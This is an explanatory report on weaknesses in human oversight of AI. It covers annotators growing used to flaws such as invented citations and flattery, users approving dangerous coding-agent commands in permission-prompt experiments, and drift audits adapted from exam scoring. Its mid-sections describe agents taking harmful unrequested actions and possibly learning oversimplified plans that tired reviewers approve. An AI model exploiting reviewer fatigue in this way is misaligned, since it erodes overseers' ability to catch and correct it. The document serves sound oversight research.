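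A penalty of 0.4 could mean that annotators notice all the invented citations but mind them less than before, or that they mind them just as much but notice only 38% of them. Clearer instructions might help with the first problem, and a tool that looks up references might help with the second.

A developer could miss the shift when checking the reward model. The usual check is whether the model predicts choices that the developer set aside before training. If those choices come from the same annotators, they contain the same shift, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out. In the half-and-half example, a reward model that favors the flawed answer predicts 52.4% of the set-aside choices correctly, while one that favors the clean answer predicts 47.6%, so the developer would reject the better model.

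The drop in the penalty from 1.0 to 0.4 is an assumption, and real shifts may be much smaller. People who read about the same misdeeds for two weeks became only slightly more lenient. But even a small shift could matter if the restraint is weak. If every annotator's penalty fell from 1.0 to 0.9, they would still choose the clean answer 52.5% of the time, but with λ at 0.1, the share of flawed answers after training would rise from 12% to 27%.

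### From a more flawed model to more exposure

Habituation could also reinforce itself. If annotators penalise a flaw less, the next version of the model may produce it more often. When developers collect new comparisons from that version, annotators see the flaw more often and may penalise it even less. Each step is plausible, but nobody has shown the whole loop in practice.

The loop can level off. Suppose habituation first raises the share of flawed answers by ten percentage points, and the added exposure raises it by three more in the next round. If each round adds 30% as much as the one before, the total rise levels off at about 14 points. The share keeps climbing only if each increase causes another at least as large. Such growth is unlikely to last if habituation works as it did in the experiment on misdeeds, where the first few repetitions had most of the effect.

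A flaw such as flattery can persist when it is very common, even if annotators never get used to it. Annotators can penalise a flaw through their choices only when one answer in a pair has it and the other doesn't. If a share q of answers has the flaw and the two answers are independent, this happens in 2q(1 − q) of pairs. That is 48% of pairs at a flaw rate of 41%, but only 18% at a rate of 90%. Developers can address this by adding answers from a different model or by asking annotators to score the flaw separately.

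Several other things could break the loop. Annotators may become more irritated by a flaw as they see more of it, which would raise the penalty. New annotators would apply the full penalty at first, unless instructions or colleagues taught them to accept the flaw. Keeping older comparisons in the training data would lower the share of labels from habituated people. Software could look up each citation and subtract a fixed amount from the reward for invented ones, so that penalty would no longer depend on whether annotators noticed or cared.

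Replacing annotators with an AI judge would break only part of the loop. A judge that developers don't retrain will not become more lenient through exposure, but it may have already learned leniency from earlier labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that such a bias could then pass from one model to another without further human involvement. For example, GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for training Tülu 3, a family of openly available models. If GPT-4o's training had made it overrate a certain kind of answer, Tülu 3 could have learned to favor such answers without any labels from the people who first rewarded them.

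## Reviewers who approve the actions of AI agents

An annotator's mistake affects a model only through later training, but a person who approves an AI agent's dangerous command can lose a database in seconds. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and their users decide all day whether to approve these actions. Before an action that might do harm, the agent can pause and display a permission prompt. The user can then allow the action once, allow all actions of that kind from then on, or refuse.

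*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products ask only "Allow this action?", while others explain the risk. By default, Claude Code shows the raw command, which can be hard to judge. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt revealed too little about what the command would do.

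### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of how closely people read permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

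Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not decline in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

The low initial refusal rate matters more than its later decline. If all the testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have approved the command. The students in the app-store experiment refused 87% of risky apps at first, but they had passed a quiz on what to refuse, whereas Anthropic's testers did not know to look for danger.

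People who are looking for danger do much better. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. Players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands. But about a third of the commands in the game were threats, and players refused many harmless ones too. For instance, 45% refused to let the agent clear a folder of build output, a routine step. Some of their success therefore came from a greater readiness to refuse.

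### Why the refusal rate fell

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compared different people and did not measure whether anyone became less careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If the command always appeared after 20 minutes, testers who clicked without reading would have got through more prompts by then. They would be overrepresented among those who saw it after many prompts, even if nobody had become less careful.

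Such sorting would have to be extreme to produce the whole fall. If careful testers refused 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones 2%, however many prompts they had seen, careful testers would have to make up 83% of the early group but only 17% of the late one. Milder sorting could still explain part of the fall. Harder commands late in the session are a less likely explanation, since the automated check blocked late commands as often as early ones. Anthropic doesn't report the size of the groups, but chance alone is also an unlikely explanation. Even with 500 testers in the early group and only 50 in the late one, the fall would be more than three times its standard error.

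If people really did become less careful, at least four explanations predict it. Further experiments could help to separate them.

| Explanation | Change that should raise refusals after 50 prompts |
|---|---|
| Habituation to the prompts | A prompt with a new color or layout |
| Tiredness | A rest, after which the prompts look the same as before |
| Learned trust | A visible mistake by the agent |
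| Rarity | Several dangerous commands earlier in the session |

A rest would also reverse some habituation, so an experimenter would need to vary the look of the prompt and the length of the rest separately. Any habituation would have been to the prompts rather than to dangerous commands, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The result therefore resembles the experiments on security warnings more than the situation of an annotator who sees invented citations every day.

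Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused routine commands, so we can't calculate their sensitivity (d′) or criterion (c). Suppose that early in a session they refused 3% of routine commands and 17% of dangerous ones, which gives a d′ of 0.93. If they later refused 0.5% of routine commands and 5% of dangerous ones, d′ would be the same, and they would only have become more reluctant to refuse. If they later refused 5% of dangerous commands but still refused 3% of routine ones, d′ would have dropped to 0.24, meaning they could barely tell the two kinds apart.

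*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports both rates for a different task. In one condition, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and 5.9% of the actions the task required, which implies a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a bias toward approval (c) of about 0.66. But more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and every prompt described its action in plain language. With only 18 prompts per person, the study also provides little evidence about what happens after 50.

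The testers had less to lose than a programmer at work. They may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting, and that refusing would only delay a paid task. Programmers do reason this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to allow an action in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual.

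Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% of the sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% where the automated check was on. This suggests that human review is also weak outside test environments. However, users could choose their mode, and those who kept the approval prompts may have been doing different work.

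The company had an interest in the result, because the same article announced that the automated check would replace prompts by default for most individual and team customers. The testers' expertise is also unclear. The article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepted that the check was better than constantly asking people, but wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection from malicious instructions. The finding that people miss most dangerous commands is plausible, but the exact rates may not apply to programmers working on their own code.

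### Approval and rejection rates

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many of them click without reading. The approval rate is weak evidence of this, because most prompts are for safe commands. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a user refuses 3% of the safe ones, the user would approve 96.9% of prompts if they caught every dangerous command and 97.0% if they caught none.

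The figure also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking for permission to run shell commands. Some may have been tired of prompts, while others may have been working where an error could do little harm.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. But people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A plan may be safe and competent but not what the user wanted, whereas a command to run the project's tests leaves little room for taste. Plans also set out the agent's intentions in ordinary language. If 39% of plans need changes and only a tiny share of commands do, users who read both equally carefully would still reject plans far more often.

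Users who reject plans may still be swayed by the agent's preferences. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent favored, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If the agent's preference had made no difference, they would have chosen it about half the time at most. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since such decisions can have more than one reasonable answer, but the analysts had less influence on the outcome than their formal role suggests.

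### How agents may wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging the safety of each step, and the agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than users can read them. After approving many prompts, they stop paying close attention. Over time, they also do less of the work themselves and lose the skill they need to judge it. The paper compares this to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less prepared to take over when a machine fails as it does more of the work.

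Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make matters worse. If a developer treats approval as a sign of success, a tired user's approval counts as much as an alert user's. Models may then learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that people approve without much thought. They present this as a possibility that researchers have not observed from start to finish.

The argument combines two processes that call for different remedies. Someone who has stopped reading prompts after an hour will probably still recognise a dangerous command if a colleague points to it, and a break may help. A break won't help someone who has lost the skill to judge commands, because they won't recognise the danger even when it is pointed out. Anthropic's experiment measured changes within a session, so it is relevant only to the first process. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues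 rely mainly on research into other uses of AI and older forms of automation.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine only returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and the person has to authorise each step. It also argues that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The first point explains why overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not why people couldn't get better at it.

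There is some evidence that reviewers can learn to catch more of an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28% of these mistakes in the first round of three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the second round. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks rather than from the feedback.

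Mitchell and colleagues agree that clearer explanations and fuller records would help, but point out that people seldom read explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The browser game tested this more directly. Some harmful commands ran a script with an ordinary name, and Wauters found that players approved these commands 52.5% of the time even though the log just above the prompt showed the script's contents.

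Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that better-trained agents will soon make oversight unnecessary. They argue that safety rules require oversight now, and that approvals from worn-out users are a poor guide for training better agents. But users do have good reason to check a reliable agent less.

### Rationing scrutiny by stakes

Many people say they check an agent's work selectively. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described adjusting their checks to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. One would not use AI output directly for a high-priority task but accepted it readily for minor ones. Another checked the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Some had decided to check less, while others noticed only afterwards that they had done so. Discovering that an AI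 had cited a nonexistent article reminded one of them to verify more.

Salerno and colleagues found a similar pattern in 18 interviews and their survey. Thirty-four percent of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, but 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests were so similar. These findings are self-reported, and people who approve prompts automatically may not know how often they do it.

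Reviewers have good reason to ration their attention this way. As with medical alerts, checking is worthwhile only when the expected harm outweighs the effort. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, spending ten seconds on each takes nearly three hours per dangerous prompt. That is worthwhile if a bad command could destroy a 40-hour week's work, but not if the damage would take an hour to repair. A programmer should therefore skim requests to run tests and read requests to delete things. Reading every prompt for ten seconds would take 50 minutes a day for someone who gets 300 of them.

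Checking fewer actions could be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that referring 500 actions a day to a person may protect less well than referring five, because each request uses up attention. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees them all and catches 5% of the dangerous ones, like Anthropic's testers late in a session, stops an average of 0.25 a day. A second reviewer who sees only the 20 riskiest actions, four of them dangerous, and catches 60% of those four stops 2.4 a day. The second reviewer would still stop more if only one of the five dangerous actions were among the 20.

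However, fewer prompts don't guarantee closer attention. In another condition of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% when they had to decide on all 18 actions. Participants who set their own rules in advance received about 11 prompts on average and approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions that reached them. The experiment therefore doesn't support the capacity argument. The argument could still hold for long sessions, since a day of 18 actions may be too short to exhaust people's attention.

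Experienced users also seem to ration their attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises Anthropic usage data in which these users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as small, but these users had not stopped supervising the agent altogether.

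Rationing works only if people can tell which actions deserve a closer look, and they often can't. In the programming experiment, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden mistake, but fixed only 28 of the mistakes. In 23 tasks, their checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again. When they missed a mistake, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

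A visible failure may help reviewers catch later mistakes, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had gone visibly wrong, but one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden mistake. This is consistent with trust returning quickly after a success, though the second group had only six people.

Anthropic's testers may have sensibly saved their attention by ignoring prompts when nothing was at stake, or they may have missed commands they would have refused had they read them. To find out, researchers could have participants work on their own projects and plant both minor and serious errors among the prompts, with safeguards against real damage. They could then check whether participants keep stopping the serious errors as the session goes on.

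## Calibration sets and drift audits

Organisations that run essay exams have much the same problem as developers who employ annotators. Many people score similar work for days or weeks, and a student's mark shouldn't depend on which day the rater read the essay. Researchers in educational testing have therefore spent decades measuring rater drift, a change over time in how a rater scores work of the same quality. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting Differential Rater Functioning over Time (DRIFT)*, looked for it with a version of the many-facet Rasch model, which researchers still use widely.

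### Telling a severe rater from weak work

A low score may mean that the work is weak or that the rater is severe. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two by comparing raters whose work overlaps. For each step on a rating scale, it gives the odds of a score of k over the score just below it:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − item difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty

In an exam, ability refers to the student and item difficulty to the question. Step difficulty accounts for some scores being harder to reach than others, for instance because raters seldom give a 5. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. The summary's quality replaced the student's ability, and a criterion such as coherence or relevance replaced the question. *Correcting Human Labels for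 Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) also applies this approach to human labels of AI outputs, which developers rarely treat as measurements that contain error.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.2, the rater has a severity of 0.3 and the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of 0.5. The log odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 0.5, so if the rater gives one of those two scores, it will be a 4 about 62% of the time. If the rater's severity falls by half a unit, that rises to 73%.

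Researchers measure drift with statistical models that let each rater's severity vary between periods. An audit for habituation would also let severity vary between flaws, because habituation is specific to the repeated flaw.

None of this works unless raters judge some outputs in more than one period. If they judge June's outputs only in June and July's only in July, lower scores in July could mean that quality fell by half a unit or that every rater became half a unit more severe. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, because the formula uses only the difference between quality and severity.

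Estimating a separate severity for every rater and day also leaves little data for each estimate, so a steady rater may seem to swing between strict and lenient. A 2022 Bayesian version of the model deals with this by assuming that a rater's severity today is probably close to yesterday's, and by estimating how far each rater tends to move. Suppose a rater's severity was 0 yesterday, and today's scores alone suggest 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3. If this rater typically moves by 0.1 a day, the model puts today's severity at 0.06. If the rater typically moves by 0.3, it puts it at 0.30. But if a usually steady rater does change overnight, perhaps because of new guidelines, the model will underestimate the change.

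In a trial of this version, ten raters scored 134 essays over four days. Most were fairly steady, but one grew more lenient over the first three days, two grew harsher over the first two days, and one changed every day. A group average would have hidden much of these changes.

Raters can also become worse at telling good work from bad without becoming harsher or more lenient. Park's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, compared the two kinds of change in simulations. Changes in severity, which resemble a shift in the criterion c, hardly affected how accurately students were classified, while changes in discrimination, which resemble a shift in d′, had a larger effect.

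When raters compare AI answers, one who becomes more lenient about everything will still choose the better of two, but one who becomes more lenient about a single flaw will start to favor answers that have it. Ordinary corrections for severity miss this shift in preference. Raj's *PEBS* adjusts a reward model's predictions for how each rater uses the scale, which reduced prediction error on the PRISM chatbot ratings by 8.58% compared with a single adjustment for all raters. But each rater gets only one adjustment, so the method can't remove leniency that has grown over time or that concerns only one flaw.

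### How much exam raters drift

Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015) reported that people who observed and scored classroom teaching drifted a great deal in their first days and kept drifting for nearly two years, and that their standards grew further apart. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that the severities of raters scoring a Golden State Examination essay instead drifted towards the mean over five successive periods. Habituation should make most raters more lenient towards the faults they see most. Neither study shows this pattern, but neither was designed to look for it, since both tracked overall scores rather than reactions to one recurring fault.

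The large early drift makes it hard to choose a baseline. New raters may still be learning to use the scale, which is a reason to start measuring after a week or two. But habituation is fastest at first, so a late baseline could miss most of it. An auditor should measure from the first day and compare new raters who are familiar with a flaw to new raters who have seldom seen it.

Hoskens and Wilson also tried to test whether feedback reduces drift. They gave reports on the raters to "table leaders", who interpreted them and passed them on. The planned comparison with a control group failed, probably because of contamination among the table leaders. For example, a leader who had seen the reports might have advised raters who were supposed to work without feedback. A developer who wants to test feedback on annotators should therefore give the feedback and control groups different supervisors.

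Drift can be very small in a large, closely monitored programme. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes research by the testing company's own staff on a multi-state school assessment from 2016 to 2018. They compared raters' scores with expert scores on benchmark answers. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and raters of short English answers became slightly more severe. Essay raters became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative drift changed students' scaled scores by less than one point, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

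This is good evidence that an organisation can keep a standard steady for years, but weaker evidence that it can do so for a single recurring flaw. A student's total combines many judgements, so growing severity on one part can offset growing leniency on another. Such offsetting doesn't help a reward model in the same way if its annotators all become more lenient towards flattery.

Raters can also change in other ways while their average severity stays the same. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) examined scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam for changes in raters' accuracy and in how they used the scale's categories. An annotator who starts giving 4s instead of 2s and 6s on a seven-point scale may keep the same average while recording much less about which answers are bad.

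### Rescoring old work

Exam organisations often check for drift by having this year's raters rescore some of last year's answers. The same method suits AI outputs, but the wrong sample can make raters appear to have drifted when they haven't.

A rater who catches 80% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will flag about 25% of all outputs if 21% are flawed. Suppose an auditor later shows the rater 50 outputs that the rater flagged and 50 that the rater passed. If the rater hasn't changed and each judgement is independent of the last, the rater will flag about 58% of the first group and 14% of the second. Flags drop from 50 to 36 although the rater is no more lenient than before. An auditor could mistake this drop for growing leniency, but it occurs because some of the original flags were false alarms that the rater is unlikely to repeat, and because the sample contains twice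 the usual share of flagged outputs.

In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) at ETS, an American testing organisation, simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, 1,000 times each. If the sample contained equal numbers of answers with each score, the usual paired tests indicated drift far too often when raters had not drifted. The tests worked properly when the sample matched the original distribution of scores.

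A random sample of old outputs therefore avoids the problem, but organisations sometimes have good reason to oversample rare scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American school survey, uses a mixed sample partly to get enough examples to find out what has gone wrong and retrain raters.

For such samples, Donoghue and Sgammato propose having a second rater score some answers during the original period. Among answers with the same original score, the analyst then compares these second scores with the new ones. In the example above, the auditor would have colleagues of equal skill judge some outputs again in the first week. If they confirm 58% of the flags then, and raters confirm 58% six weeks later, nothing has changed. In the simulations, tests of this kind that combined the results by pooling or weighting falsely reported drift in only about 2% of cases, whatever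 the sample.

Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that agreement rates have the same weakness. Their warning also applies when software gives the first scores. For example, a developer might ask people to check 100 outputs that an AI judge flagged and 100 that it passed. The agreement rate in that sample can differ greatly from the rate in ordinary work.

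### A drift audit step by step

No standard audit exists for people who judge AI outputs, but the methods of exam scoring suggest one.

1. **Choose the flaws and settle the labels.** Someone looks up every citation. For flattery, several people label each answer independently, and the auditor records how they split. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) describes how developers filter out or give less weight to items that people disagree about. A calibration set chosen that way would contain only clear cases, whereas a change of standard should show first in borderline ones.

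2. **Divide the calibration set.** A fixed part comes up in every period and gives the most direct comparison. A fresh part contains items that each rater sees only once. The auditor assigns the fresh items to periods at random, so that later ones are no harder on average.

3. **Include sound items.** Some should resemble the flawed ones, such as genuine articles with unlikely titles. Without them, the auditor can't count false alarms or calculate d′ and c.

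4. **Add hidden repeats.** These come at random from each rater's own earlier work. Some should return within days, to show how inconsistent the rater is before any drift has had time to build up. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only 68% of their preferences after three days, so a similar figure after six weeks would not be evidence of drift.

5. **Mix in outputs from earlier versions of the model.** They should appear in random order alongside new ones, with nothing to identify the version.

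6. **Calculate the results for each flaw.** For every rater and period, the auditor works out the catch rate for each type of flaw, the false-alarm rate, and d′ and c. A single overall catch rate could stay level while the rate for invented citations falls.

7. **Keep a log of other changes.** Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden shifts around new guidelines, new model versions and changes of policy at the firm supplying the annotators. They also suggest using time stamps to reconstruct sessions and breaks.

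For the hidden repeats, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which considers only the labels that changed and tests whether significantly more changed in one direction than in the other. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* applied it to repeated labels of "annoying" phrases and found no significant shift. The paper also notes that if annotators become stricter halfway through, random order means the change affects phrases from old and new papers alike, so the comparison between them remains more trustworthy than either rate alone.

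Having raters judge the old outputs again shows how much of a fall in flags is due to the raters and how much to the model. Suppose the share of flawed outputs drops from 41% to 21%, while the raters go from flagging 80% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones to flagging 60% and 3%. Flags per 1,000 outputs then fall from 387 to 150. When the raters judge a random sample of the old outputs again, they flag 264 per 1,000. The old outputs haven't changed, so the change in the raters accounts for 123 of the 237 missing flags, and the improvement in the model accounts for the other 114. Without the old outputs, a developer might credit the model with the whole fall.

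### How many flawed items an audit needs

An audit that is too small will usually miss a real decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of flawed items in each period should be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290. The table shows how quickly the number grows as the change gets smaller, and how many ordinary outputs an auditor would need to collect to find that many flaws.

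| Fall in catch rate | Flawed items per period | Outputs, if 21% are flawed | Outputs, if 2% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 78 | 370 | 3,900 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 1,380 | 14,500 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 5,190 | 54,500 |

A prepared calibration set avoids most of this collecting, but raters still have to judge the items. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, the company Qure.ai's account of its own labelling, describes batches of 30 audio recordings that each contain three hidden items with known answers. Annotators do at most two batches a day. Even if all the hidden items were flawed, one annotator would need about 48 working days to judge 290 of them. Three annotators could finish in about 16 days, but their combined result would measure the group and might hide one person's decline.

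Repeating the same items in both periods can reduce the number needed. Suppose that, of all the items, a rater catches 15% only in the first period and 5% only in the second. The catch rate has then fallen by ten percentage points, and about 155 items are enough to detect the drop. The reduction depends on how consistently the rater judges each item. If the two judgements of an item were unrelated, detecting the same drop would take nearly 300 items.

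Showing that a decline is specific to one flaw takes more items than showing the decline alone. If the catch rate for invented citations falls from 80% to 70% while the rate for other flaws stays at 80%, the auditor needs about 540 items of each kind in each period to have the same chance of detecting the difference. It is better to name the suspected flaw in advance, because an auditor who runs separate, independent tests on ten types of flaw has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" change when nothing has changed.

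False alarms need a sample of their own. Detecting a fall from 10% to 3% takes about 190 sound items in each period.

These figures assume that judgements are independent. When they come in groups, such as all the judgements by one rater, the required number is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. Suppose different people work in the two periods, each judges 29 flawed items, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is then 2.4, so the audit needs about 700 judgements per period from 24 people. Ten people judging 70 items each would produce as many judgements, but only as much information as 157 independent ones. Following the same people over time is more efficient because lasting differences between them cancel out.

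### How an audit can go wrong

Raters may remember the fixed items or learn the answers from colleagues who have seen them. If a rater's true catch rate has dropped from 80% to 70%, but the rater remembers a quarter of the items and gets those right, the measured rate will be 77.5%, which hides most of the decline. Fresh items reveal the problem, because the rater will do worse on them than on the fixed ones. An auditor can also replace a few fixed items each period and keep the rest to compare results across periods.

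Raters may also recognise a test and try harder. An outdated style or a reference to last year's news can reveal that an output is old. The radiologists' higher miss rate in ordinary screening suggests that good results on a recognisable test are weak evidence about everyday work. But open test items can be better when the aim is to help raters correct themselves. *The Annotator Calibration Gap* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends known "anchor cases" for this purpose.

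Open and hidden calibration items can measure different things. A rater who catches 90% of flaws in open items but 60% in equally hard hidden ones knows the standard but doesn't always apply it. More training probably won't help that rater much, though it might help one who does badly on both. Hidden items, like errors inserted into live work, make flaws more common. If 2% of a queue is flawed and a tenth of it is replaced with flawed calibration items, the flawed share rises to nearly 12%, which could itself make raters more likely to flag items. Keeping the proportion of calibration items constant at least makes results comparable across periods.

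Agreement between raters is a poor substitute for checking them against known answers. Suppose 21% of outputs are flawed and two raters judge them independently. At first each rater flags 80% of the flawed outputs and 10% of the sound ones; later each flags only 60% and 3%. Their agreement rises from 79% to 85% because both now pass nearly all the sound outputs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, barely changes, from 0.44 to 0.42. A manager who watched only these figures would see no sign that each rater was missing twice as many flaws.

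A large team of annotators offers no protection against a flaw they have all got used to. This limits the Qure.ai account's argument that statistics can compensate for errors in a team of thirty, while a mistake shared by a team of three goes unnoticed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend looking for raters whose ratings shift at the same time. That can reveal a sudden change, but a slow one may have no clear starting point, and only labels from outside the team will show it.

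Discarding uncertain judgements can hide drift as well. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only strong preferences to test its models, because people were so inconsistent about slight ones. This is reasonable for testing a model, but in a drift audit it would remove the close comparisons, where habituation matters most.

Finally, the reference labels can become outdated. An answer that correctly names a country's prime minister in March may be wrong by June. Outdated labels for flattery are harder to notice, because they depend on what the people who wrote them considered excessive. *The Eval That Converges, Then Quietly Collapses* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes how new raters learn from the decisions of those they replace. After two or three changes of staff, the reference labels may reflect one group's reading of the guidelines, and raters who match them perfectly may all share that group's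 blind spots. The blog presents this as practical experience, without measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. The problem is also hard to detect from inside, since every new rater passes the test.

When several raters begin to disagree with the same reference label, the auditor should check the label before retraining the raters. People from outside the project can relabel a random sample of the reference items without seeing the old answers. If their labels match the old ones, the raters' standards have probably drifted. If they agree with the raters, either the label was wrong or wider standards have changed, and the developer has to decide which standard the model should meet. Old labels are worth keeping, along with their dates and the guidelines used at the time, because replacing them would make it impossible to compare results with earlier periods.

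A developer can also check raters for drift by comparing their labels with those of an unchanged copy of an AI judge. The judge's standard won't drift from exposure, so if the gap between its labels and the raters' grows on the same old outputs, the raters have changed. But the judge can't establish what the right standard is. Sachdeva and Boudol's *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted many-facet Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech and found that the language models differed systematically from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale. The judge may also make different mistakes on a new model's outputs, so a gap that appears only there could come from the judge.

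## Rotation, breaks, planted errors and second reviewers

A break may help a tired rater but do little for a habituated one. An organisation whose raters are catching a smaller share of flaws should therefore find out why before paying for breaks, rotation or extra reviewers. Most trials of these remedies took place in airports and laboratories, so their results apply to AI work only by analogy.

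### Breaks and session limits

European rules require airport security officers to take a ten-minute break or switch to another task after at most 20 minutes of examining X-ray images of bags. The limit apparently comes from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening, and it makes staffing harder. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer sessions at an international airport for 18 weeks. They randomly divided officers into two groups and analysed the results of 22 who could screen for up to an hour and 19 who kept to about 20 minutes.

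The screening software added simulated threats to some images. Officers with long sessions caught 85.5% of these and officers with short sessions caught 85.7%. With so few officers, the true difference could be about four percentage points in either direction. Within long sessions, the catch rate fell only when officers worked quickly, which they did for about 15% of images. An earlier airport study, cited by Buser and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Officers who examined more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of simulated threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

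The trial doesn't show that a full hour is safe for everyone. Officers in the long-session group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. The 15 who answered a survey said screening became difficult after about 39 minutes. Differences between officers explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in catches as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. An airport might therefore gain more from choosing and training its officers well than from changing the timetable.

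In a simulation by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), screeners worked for an hour with or without ten-minute breaks. Neither group's performance fell, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress. Another experiment cited in the airport study found that novices did equally well with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked. This fits the evidence from English mammogram readers, who also chose their own breaks. Annotators could probably do the same, as long as a quota or payment per item doesn't discourage them from stopping.

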